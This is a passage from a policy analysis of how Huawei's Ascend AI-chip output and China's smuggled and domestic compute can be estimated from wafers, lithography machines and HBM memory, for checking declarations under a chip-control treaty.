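A location law would help Washington find American chips abroad, but it would provide no information about Huawei's chips. Because it covers chips in foreign countries, it also would not create a register of chips inside the United States that Beijing could check.

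### How Huawei bought dies from TSMC

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, placed orders with TSMC in 2023 and 2024 for what turned out to be the logic dies of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. The later 910C uses two dies per chip, so that was enough for 1.45 million 910Cs if every die worked.

TSMC presumably knew exactly how many wafers it had made for Sophgo, but it was wrong about the real customer and the purpose of the chips. BIS explained in its 2025 rule how this can happen. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and even with the file it can be hard to tell how powerful the finished chip will be. The customer can also keep each die below the size that triggers suspicion and have another company package several together. BIS therefore based its presumption on the manufacturing process, which the foundry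 knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry can check with the packager, because these are easier to verify.

Sophgo would now face a licence requirement because it is Chinese. A front company in Taiwan or a friendly country could still try to qualify as authorized, but the 2025 reporting terms would require TSMC to give the US government the company's name and the number of chips it bought. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make its networking chips and server processors.

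An accounting scheme should track dies as well as customers. If TSMC and the packagers had been required to match every large die to a finished chip, 2.9 million dies would have been unaccounted for, regardless of which customer was named on the order.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Smugglers deal in finished chips, which leave the factory with genuine paperwork and disappear later. Epoch AI's report *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled, with a median of 660,000. It estimates the same flow in two ways, from chips that went missing outside China and from chips on sale inside it.

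The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, but the Commerce Department put it on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

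Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China. It treats the Supermicro figure, for example, as somewhere between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Then it scales up for cases that nobody caught:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The biggest unknown is the share of diverted chips that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a range of 10–80% (a footnote has 10–60%). If the known cases brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, the real total would be 600,000 at 25% detection, under 190,000 at 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI's own diversion model has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

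The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. Estimated sales per seller range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The ceiling is higher for the months in 2025 when the US restricted the H20, because one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers arranged to import themselves, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the total. This gives a median of 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

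Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from both distributions, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the two estimates' errors are unrelated. But both depend heavily on what journalists happened to find, and some cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

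Two earlier estimates agree fairly well with Epoch AI's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

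New allegations could also push the total up. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* mentions suspicions that $7.5 billion of chips were diverted in the Megaspeed affair, more than four times the value in Epoch AI's list. In October 2026, however, Nvidia called the diversion found so far insignificant. Epoch AI's median estimate of the diversion is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but it is close to Huawei's entire estimated output for 2024 and 2025.

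### What Beijing can demand

The Chinese government may know more about smuggled chips than the US government does. Selling them is legal in China, as Epoch AI notes, and the dealers advertise. Chinese officials could question dealers and data centers directly, while American officials have to rely on the smuggling cases they detect.

Chinese customs officers can also count the American chips that enter openly. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the US restricted their export in April 2025. But chips shipped from Taiwan to Texas never pass through Chinese customs.

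China's dominance in raw materials could give it some information about foreign factories. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, coatings and electronics. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced controls on foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025) calls this the ministry's first attempt to apply such controls outside China and compares it to the American foreign direct product rule.

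The ministry's Announcement No. 61 would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before exporting goods in which the listed rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. It called for case-by-case review of applications connected with making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines and materials for producing them. The logic threshold would cover every leading AI chip, but the memory threshold describes flash storage and so may not have covered HBM. Chinese export-control law requires applicants to document the end user and end use, so the applications could have shown Beijing which suppliers served which plants.

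Even in full operation, the rule would have been a poor way to count chips, because it did not require chipmakers to report their output. Much of the rare earth content is also in the machinery, which lasts for years and makes many kinds of chip. A surge in licence applications from toolmakers might show that TSMC was expanding, but not how many Nvidia dies it was making. The American foundry reports, by contrast, must include the quantity sold.

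As of early December 2026, the chip provisions had not taken full effect. The controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Beijing suspended them in November 2025 for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

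China still requires case-by-case licences to export seven other rare earths under rules from April 2025, according to the Global Rift newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It has suspended until 27 January 2027 its ban on sending gallium and germanium, both used in semiconductors, to the United States, but VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that general licensing requirements still apply. Chinese officials therefore still receive some information about who buys these materials and why.

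## Estimating Chinese output from wafers, lithography and memory

Customs and licence records can show that memory or machines entered China, but no foreign record shows how many Ascend chips Huawei finished. Analysts can still estimate Huawei's supply of wafers, lithography machines and memory, and calculate how many chips each would allow. The lowest of these figures is their estimate of the most chips Huawei could have made.

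The formulas are simple:

chips from logic = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

chips from memory = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

wafers from lithography = machines × exposures per hour × hours in use ÷ exposures per wafer

Packaging yield appears in the first two because the dies and memory in a failed package are usually lost too. Epoch AI uses the same relationships in reverse for American chips, starting from sales and working back to the wafers and memory consumed. Huawei's sales are unknown, so its output has to be calculated forward from wafers and memory, and nearly every input is an estimate.

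### What SMIC's wafers allow

The Ascend 910C holds two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 106 such dies on paper, but rectangles waste space around the edge of a circle. A standard approximation for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

This gives 106 − 26, or about 80 dies.

In what they call a conservative estimate, Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They think Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of these wafers a month, which would have room for 1.6 million dies, or 19.2 million over a year. They write that this many wafers could yield "millions" of Ascend dies per month, but that can't be right for a die this size, and they probably meant per year.

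Nobody outside the two companies knows how many of those dies would work. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites SemiAnalysis for a defect density near 0.14 for SMIC's 7-nanometer process, about double that of two TSMC processes. If the unit is defects per square centimetre, as is usual, the yield formula e^(−DA), where D is defect density and A is die area, gives 39% for a 665 mm² die. Epoch AI's hypothetical phone chip, with a 70% yield at 137 mm², implies a density of about 0.26. At that density, the 665 mm² die would yield 18%, close to the 20% that Cambricon reportedly gets on its largest dies. The table applies these assumptions and two higher ones to 20,000 wafers a month, and assumes that 80% of packages survive.

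| Assumed die yield | Working dies per year | Ascend 910Cs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 3.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 39% | 7.5 million | 3.0 million |
| 50% | 9.6 million | 3.8 million |
| 100% | 19.2 million | 7.7 million |

The 80% packaging yield is Epoch AI's assumption. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites roughly 75%, from industry sources who spoke to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Using 75% would lower every result by about 6%, far smaller than the uncertainty about die yield.

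Even the lowest row is well above the 805,000 Ascends of all types that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025. They conclude that wafers no longer limit Huawei's output. As further evidence, they cite trade talks in which Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is decent evidence, although negotiators' requests also depend on what they think they can get.

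The conclusion depends on the wafer count. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese production at 22/28 nanometers and below, and infers that SMIC's 7-nanometer lines process considerably fewer. If only 10,000 wafers a month were available for Ascends and the yield were 18%, Huawei could make only about 690,000 910Cs a year, and wafers might be the scarcest input after all.

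McGuire is more sceptical still in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He notes that the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the older 910C, and suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910-series dies, with TSMC making the rest. Epoch AI interprets the same design change as a way to get more working dies from a poor process. Both interpretations imply that SMIC had trouble making large dies, but they differ a lot on how much it was producing.

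The 950's smaller dies also mean that SMIC would get more working dies from each wafer. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², and their yield would be 57% at the lower defect density or 35% at the higher one. That would give roughly 82 or 51 working dies per wafer, compared with 31 or 14 for the 910C. An inspector who counted the wafers perfectly but misidentified the chip on them could misestimate the number of working dies by a factor of about three.

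Plants outside SMIC matter too. Reuters reported, according to TrendForce, that Huali Microelectronics, part of China's second-largest foundry group, is preparing its own 7-nanometer process and aims for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At a yield of 39%, 5,000 wafers a month would supply dies for about 750,000 910Cs a year, so an estimate that overlooked a line that size could miss nearly as much as Huawei's entire 2025 output. Patel and colleagues think Huawei's own plants, which they trace through shell companies and equipment purchases, could eventually make more than SMIC does.

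### What the lithography machines allow

*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates how much advanced logic China could print by counting its immersion machines. These are deep-ultraviolet tools that put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Counting them looks attractive because one foreign company, ASML, makes almost all of them. ASML shipped 129 worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of sales, so Fedasiuk and Torres infer that China got about 90.

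Each machine can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Fedasiuk and Torres give a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million exposures per machine per year, which is 275 an hour running nonstop. At that rate, ninety machines could make about 216 million exposures a year.

The next step is to divide by the number of exposures each wafer needs. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7-nanometer logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen layers are too fine for a single exposure on these machines, so the plant exposes each of them two to four times. If 68 layers need one exposure each and 12 need two to four, a wafer needs 92 to 116 exposures. The 90 machines could then process 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers a year.

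Fedasiuk and Torres give a slightly higher estimate of "several million". They may be assuming that plants print the coarser layers on older machines, as chipmakers generally do. If only 50 exposures per wafer needed an immersion machine, for example, the ceiling would rise to 4.3 million wafers. Tom's Hardware cites another count of roughly 19 masks for multiple patterning in a process like SMIC's, but that count stops at the second layer of metal wiring, so it can't directly replace the 92 to 116.

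Even 1.9 million wafers would be enough for about 24 million 910Cs at a 39% die yield, which is 30 times Huawei's output in 2025, and this counts only the machines bought in a single year. A ceiling this high is almost useless for checking a declaration of Chinese chip output.

The logic ceiling is so high partly because the calculation ignores maintenance and every other machine in the plant. It also assumes that all 90 machines are used for advanced logic, although some went to plants making older types of chip and memory makers need them too. CXMT uses multiple patterning on immersion machines to make its most advanced memory, so one machine can't count fully towards both the logic ceiling and the memory ceiling.

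The number of machines is also uncertain. Fedasiuk and Torres apply China's share of sales to the number of units and put the total Chinese fleet of immersion machines at "several hundred". AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says China imported about 180 deep-ultraviolet machines between 2021 and 2024. The two figures could be compatible if China already had a large fleet in 2021, but then half of the imports from those four years would have arrived in 2024. Chinese-made machines will make the count harder, and Tom's Hardware reports that nobody has disclosed how many wafers an hour the first ones can process.

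Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter export controls, and a large capacity figure helps their case. But their main conclusion, that China's machines can print the 1.6 million logic dies Huawei wants in 2026, would hold even if their estimate of 1.9 million wafers were more than 30 times too high. At the lower defect density, that many dies would take only about 20,000 wafers for the 950 or 50,000 for the 910C.

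### What is left of the foreign memory

Memory gives a much lower ceiling. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese firms acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, as does Epoch AI. A 910C takes eight stacks, so Patel and colleagues say this is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That is an upper bound, because it assumes that Huawei gets every stack and no package fails. If Huawei gets 80% of the stacks and 80% of the packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the same stockpile supports an estimated 1.04 million. The two figures are easy to confuse when both are described as "what the stockpile supports".

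Epoch AI then works out how much memory was left at the start of 2026 by subtracting the memory in the chips Huawei had made since late 2024. Those chips include 910Bs, which each have one logic die and four memory stacks.

| Step | Calculation | Stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stacks acquired before the US controls | | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 13.0 million × 0.8 | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | −1.5 million |
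| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | | 2.8 million |

With eight stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

This remainder is sensitive to the estimate of the opening stockpile because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the stockpile were 10% bigger, Huawei would have another 1.04 million stacks, and the remainder would rise by 37%, to 384,000 chips. If it were 10% smaller, the remainder would fall to 176,000. If it were 9.5 million stacks, 27% below the estimate, Huawei would have run out before the year began.

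The other assumptions matter about as much. The remainder would be 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stacks and 410,000 if it got 90%. At the 75% packaging yield that the Washington think tank heard about, the remainder would be 215,000. All three alternatives are plausible. An agreement that asked China to declare its unused HBM could replace the subtraction with one number, which inspectors could try to check by counting stacks in a warehouse.

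### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

The remainder of the stockpile is one part of a larger model. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by matching each source of memory to the chip that can use it:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably low-power memory, which CXMT could supply | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining foreign stockpile, topped up by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
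| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The matching matters because the chips can't all use the same memory. The stockpile is mostly an older generation of HBM in 16 GB stacks. The 950DT needs faster memory, and even its smaller version takes four 24 GB stacks. Epoch AI therefore assigns the older stacks to the 910C, which is known to have used them, and reserves the newer memory for the 950DT. An analyst who only added up gigabytes might wrongly think Huawei could use the stockpile for its newest chip.

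The older 910C makes up 29% of Huawei's chips but 39% of their computing power. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s come to about 540,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is 880,000, so the 430,000 910Cs must account for about 340,000, or roughly 0.8 each. A 10% error in the opening stockpile would shift Huawei's total by about 7% in chips and 9% in H100-equivalents. It would shift the 910C estimate by a larger percentage, because that estimate is a fragile remainder.

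The 910C estimate also has to be consistent with the supply of logic dies. Patel and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei used at least 2.5 million large dies in those years, if 80% of packages worked. Another 430,000 910Cs would take the total to about 3.5 million. TSMC supplied about 2.9 million through the Sophgo orders, so SMIC would have to make at least 600,000. That would take 20,000 to 45,000 wafers in all, which looks feasible. But if McGuire is right that SMIC made few or none of these dies, Huawei may have too few to use up its memory, in which case 430,000 is too high.

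The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends most on timing. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 as the rate reached in December and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Much of the memory that CXMT starts in 2026 therefore ends up in chips that Huawei finishes in 2027. Without these two adjustments, the same factory plans would imply about 960,000 chips in 2026, four times as many.

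Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sends all of it to Huawei. It assumes that Huawei will use the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which has shorter stacks that CXMT is more likely to be able to make in volume. If Huawei chose the 144 GB version, the same number of memory dies would supply only 160,000 chips.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT's memory would support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, but it implies that CXMT will make less memory. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks to go into 910Cs, which use eight each. Epoch AI expects the stacks to go into 950DTs, which use four each, so its chip count would require only about 1.4 million stacks from CXMT if 80% of packages work.

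Epoch AI points out that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because half the total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than a calculation from inputs, and two reports of Huawei's plans should agree. The match tests the memory model only for the other 750,000 chips, and it compares them with a reported plan rather than finished output.

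### Inferring smuggled memory from two companies' revenue

Smuggled memory contributes to two lines of the table. The 80,000 950DTs use memory smuggled in 2026. Memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the old stockpile for about 150,000 more 910Cs, which raises that line from 280,000 to 430,000. In total, 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on memory that crossed a border unrecorded.

Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue published by CoAsia and Faraday, the two suspected suppliers. It counts revenue above a baseline for normal business as sales of smuggled HBM and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It then assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. If it also allowed for packaging losses of 20%, its chip numbers correspond to excess revenue of about $450 million for 2025 and $180 million for 2026.

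The baseline is a judgement, and revenue can exceed it for innocent reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, rose by 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026. A memory distributor could have nearly doubled its revenue that quarter without selling any more memory. Epoch AI's write-up does not mention a correction for this.

The price per gigabyte also has a large effect. At $30 instead of $15, the same revenue would buy half as much memory. Elsewhere in its report, Epoch AI calls $15 "very conservative" when estimating the cost of a huge smuggling operation. A low price is conservative there because it lowers the estimated cost, but here it raises the estimated number of chips. The method also can't detect smuggling by anyone else, which would make the estimate too low.

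Patel and colleagues cited the two companies' return to normal revenue by September 2025 as a sign that the trade had stopped. Epoch AI's estimate nevertheless includes smuggled memory in 2026, so either the excess revenue returned or the two groups use different baselines. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative" and says to treat it as a scenario. For checking a declaration, it would be safer to show the total both with smuggling (1.5 million) and without it (1.27 million).

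### The chip that doesn't need HBM

The memory approach assumes that HBM is scarce and that AI chips need it, but the 950PR probably doesn't use it. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's specifications and from what appears to be a photograph of it. The 950PR moves data to and from memory at half the speed of the 910C, and the memory in the photograph is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is LPDDR, the low-power kind used in phones, or something close to it. It could also be a custom type that CXMT designed for Huawei.

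Slower memory limits a chip less when it processes prompts than when it generates answers. An AI model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. It then generates the answer piece by piece, rereading its stored data each time. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which suits the second.

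In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models. If China had then declared 1.5 million, an American inspector who accepted their ceiling would have suspected a false declaration or enormous smuggling. The simpler explanation would have been that half the chips used a different memory.

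LPDDR supply doesn't set a comparable limit on output. At 128 GB each, 750,000 of the 950PR chips need about as much memory as 8 million phones with 12 GB each. CXMT was already making LPDDR in volume, and a shift of this size between phones and AI chips would be hard to detect from outside. Logic wafer capacity wouldn't provide a useful limit either. Making all 1.07 million of the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take only about 2,700 to 4,400 wafers a month, or 5–7% of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026.

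That leaves packaging and demand for a chip with slow memory. There is little public data on China's packaging capacity. Epoch AI says that Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips of this kind, but that plans can change when memory is scarce enough. An agreement that monitored only HBM would give Huawei another reason to change its plans.

### Testing a declaration against a ceiling

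Suppose China declared that Huawei had made 400,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese memory in 2026. That would look high against Epoch AI's best estimate of 240,000, but it would be possible, because CXMT might have expanded early in the year instead of late. If CXMT had devoted 30,000 wafers a month to HBM all year, with no delay before the chips were finished, Huawei could have made about 960,000. A declaration of 1.2 million would exceed even that generous estimate, and inspectors could fairly demand to know where the memory came from.

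A point estimate uses the most likely value for each input, so actual output will often be higher or lower. An upper bound uses the defensible value for each input that gives the highest output. It is a less accurate estimate, but a declaration above it needs an explanation. Epoch AI notes that its HBM-based figures would still be valid upper bounds on Chinese output if packaging or logic turned out to be scarcer than HBM. This applies only to chips that use HBM, and only if the assumptions about CXMT's wafers and yields are generous enough.

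A state that wanted to cheat on a limit would more likely declare too few chips than too many. An upper bound on production can't prove that it did so, but it does limit how many chips could be hidden. If the upper bound were 960,000 and China declared 240,000, up to 720,000 chips could be missing from the declaration. To show that some actually were missing, inspectors would need a lower bound. HBM is better for this than wafers, because it has few uses outside AI chips and similar processors, whereas SMIC could have used the wafers for phone processors. If CXMT had delivered memory for 400,000 chips and Huawei could show neither the chips nor the unused stacks, inspectors would have reason to suspect that some chips were undeclared.

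China could also overstate its production in a declaration. If an agreement set future quotas in proportion to past production, China would gain from claiming that Huawei had made more chips than it had, and an upper bound would directly limit such claims.

### The same arithmetic for American chips

Chinese analysts can do these calculations for Nvidia with much better data. Epoch AI calculates TSMC's advanced wafer output by dividing the revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. Its quarterly estimates for the 3-nanometer process in 2025 are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. But SemiAnalysis and UBS disagree on whether SMIC's 7-nanometer capacity is above or below 45,000 wafers a month.

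For US companies too, memory limits chip output more tightly than logic wafers do. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers. With the same mix of chips, buying all the remaining HBM would have let them raise output by only about a ninth. Micron puts the HBM market at about $35 billion for that year, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion. The split by quarter is less certain, because memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately.

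Epoch AI also tested its component costs for an American chip. When the US restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing this by the estimated cost of making an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches the range in independent reports. Huawei has published no comparable write-off, so no one can test the assumptions for the Ascend this way.

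## How far published estimates disagree, and what an error would cost

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 Ascend chips to just over 800,000. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000". Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* also quotes his warning against taking "too much comfort" from the number. The highest comes from the market research firm IDC, as reported by Reuters and in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

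| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 (Zafar) | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend "production capacity" | Government assessment, method unpublished |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans (McGuire) | 300,000–400,000 | Planned AI chips | Inside sources |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Finished Ascends of all types | Forecast from wafers, yield and memory |
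| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced | Draws on other analysts' estimates |
| IDC, full-year data (The Decoder) | 812,000 | AI chips shipped within China | Market research, method unpublished |

The last three figures are not all independent. Epoch AI's number probably draws heavily on the estimate by Patel and colleagues, who were forecasting the last third of the year. IDC's is the best candidate for an independent check. IDC also gives 116,000 chips for Cambricon, within about 1% of the sales in Cambricon's annual report, but it may have copied that number, and Huawei publishes no comparable figure that IDC could have copied.

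IDC's American figure, about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, is harder to explain. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculates from Nvidia's sales that the company made only 460,000 H20s, its main legal AI chip for China, that year. Smuggled chips could account for some of the difference, but IDC is probably also counting many weaker cards.

### What the 200,000 may have meant

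Some of the fourfold gap could come from the two sides counting different things, but confusing dies with chips doesn't explain it. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 of the 805,000 chips to be 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the rest were single-die 910Bs, the total would be about 1.46 million dies. A die count would be higher than the chip count, but Kessler's figure is lower. Counting only 910Cs doesn't explain much of the gap either, since 653,000 is still more than three times his figure.

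A more promising explanation is that the Commerce Department counted only chips that Huawei could make from Chinese dies, in which case Kessler's 200,000 and Patel and colleagues' 805,000 could both be right. If SMIC supplied the dies for 200,000 910Cs in 2025, the rest came from Huawei's TSMC stockpile, and 80% of packages worked, Huawei would have used roughly 2 million of its 2.9 million TSMC dies over 2024 and 2025.

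But Kessler also said that "most or all" of the chips would go to companies in China, which suggests he meant finished products. This explanation also only shifts the disagreement to how many dies SMIC makes. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had the memory to finish. Different definitions can't explain a gap that large, and the gap matters more every year as the Taiwanese dies run out.

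The definitions have confused careful readers too. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips that year. That range is close to Patel and colleagues' September forecast for 2026, which covered only chips with Chinese memory, though McGuire may have been using an earlier estimate. He took 400,000 as the top of the public range and tested 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption. Three months earlier, Patel and colleagues had published a central forecast of almost the same number.

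McGuire's main conclusion holds whether Huawei made 400,000 chips or 800,000. By his arithmetic, the lower figure would have given Huawei just under 3% of Nvidia's 2025 output in computing power, and the higher figure about 5%. Huawei is far behind either way, which is enough to settle an argument about export controls. But a treaty that set China's quota from Huawei's past production would need a more precise estimate, because the higher figure would double the quota.

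Now that the year is over, the best public figure for finished chips is about 800,000. The Commerce Department's number was either a poor estimate of that total or a reasonable estimate of something narrower, and the department has published nothing that shows which.

### Two estimates of all the computing power China can use

Huawei's output is only part of what China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study, estimates the total twice, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. The first added up chips by source and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

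| Source of chips | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the total. It seems to have added the low ends of the four estimates, which sum to 1.75 million, and the high ends, which sum to 4.8 million. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, combining them in the usual way (the square root of the sum of squares) gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

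On the other hand, some of the individual ranges may be too narrow. A single US indictment, in the Supermicro case, led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTalk also seems overconfident in its count of Chinese-designed chips. It says these numbers can come directly from company reports, but Huawei accounts for 78% of the count and publishes no unit figures.

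The rented chips are the largest item and the least certain, and treaty negotiators would have trouble deciding which country to count them under. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A register would list those chips under Malaysia if it went by territory, probably under the United States if it went by ownership, and under China if it went by use. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say, though Beijing could presumably ask ByteDance how much it rents.

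The second analyst worked backwards from what Chinese AI systems do. In that part, ChinaTalk estimates that running AI models for users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working nonstop. Chips that serve users sit idle some of the time, so the estimate divides this by 55% to get 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The last step is to divide by the share of all China's chips that is doing anything at a given moment:

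total chips = 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

That 20% comes from conversations and other people's estimates. The answer would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, so the match with the supply estimate depends almost entirely on one uncertain number. If the people who suggested 20% already had a rough idea of how many chips China owns, the second estimate isn't really independent of estimates like the first.

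The two totals also may not cover the same chips. The demand estimate describes its total as China's stock of chips and defines the 20% as a share of every chip China has ever purchased. The supply estimate reaches 2.8 million only by including a million rented chips. Without them, its total is 1.8 million, and the demand figure is more than 50% higher. The useful part of the demand estimate may be the 558,000 chips, taken as a minimum. If the workload estimates are right, China could hardly do the work it is seen to do with fewer.

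Even those are open to challenge. One ChinaTalk reader pointed out that, according to the Chinese government, the country's AI systems process 140 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, which would imply 7.3 million H100-equivalents. The reader seems to have used ChinaTalk's own conversion rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100 per hour. But Epoch AI cites a test in which changing only the software raised the output of the same Nvidia hardware from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip, so token counts are weak evidence of how many chips produced them.

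### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own total. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the National Data Administration's figure for "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops, where a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. China Daily (2026) reports that the industry ministry had already announced the same total in January, without saying what kind of operations.

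Gao's report does say. The figure is for FP16, or 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at about half its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI puts the H100's 16-bit rate at 0.989 petaflops, so the conversion is:

1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

Anyone who assumed 8-bit arithmetic would get 800,000. The same mistake could happen in a treaty declaration that left out the number format.

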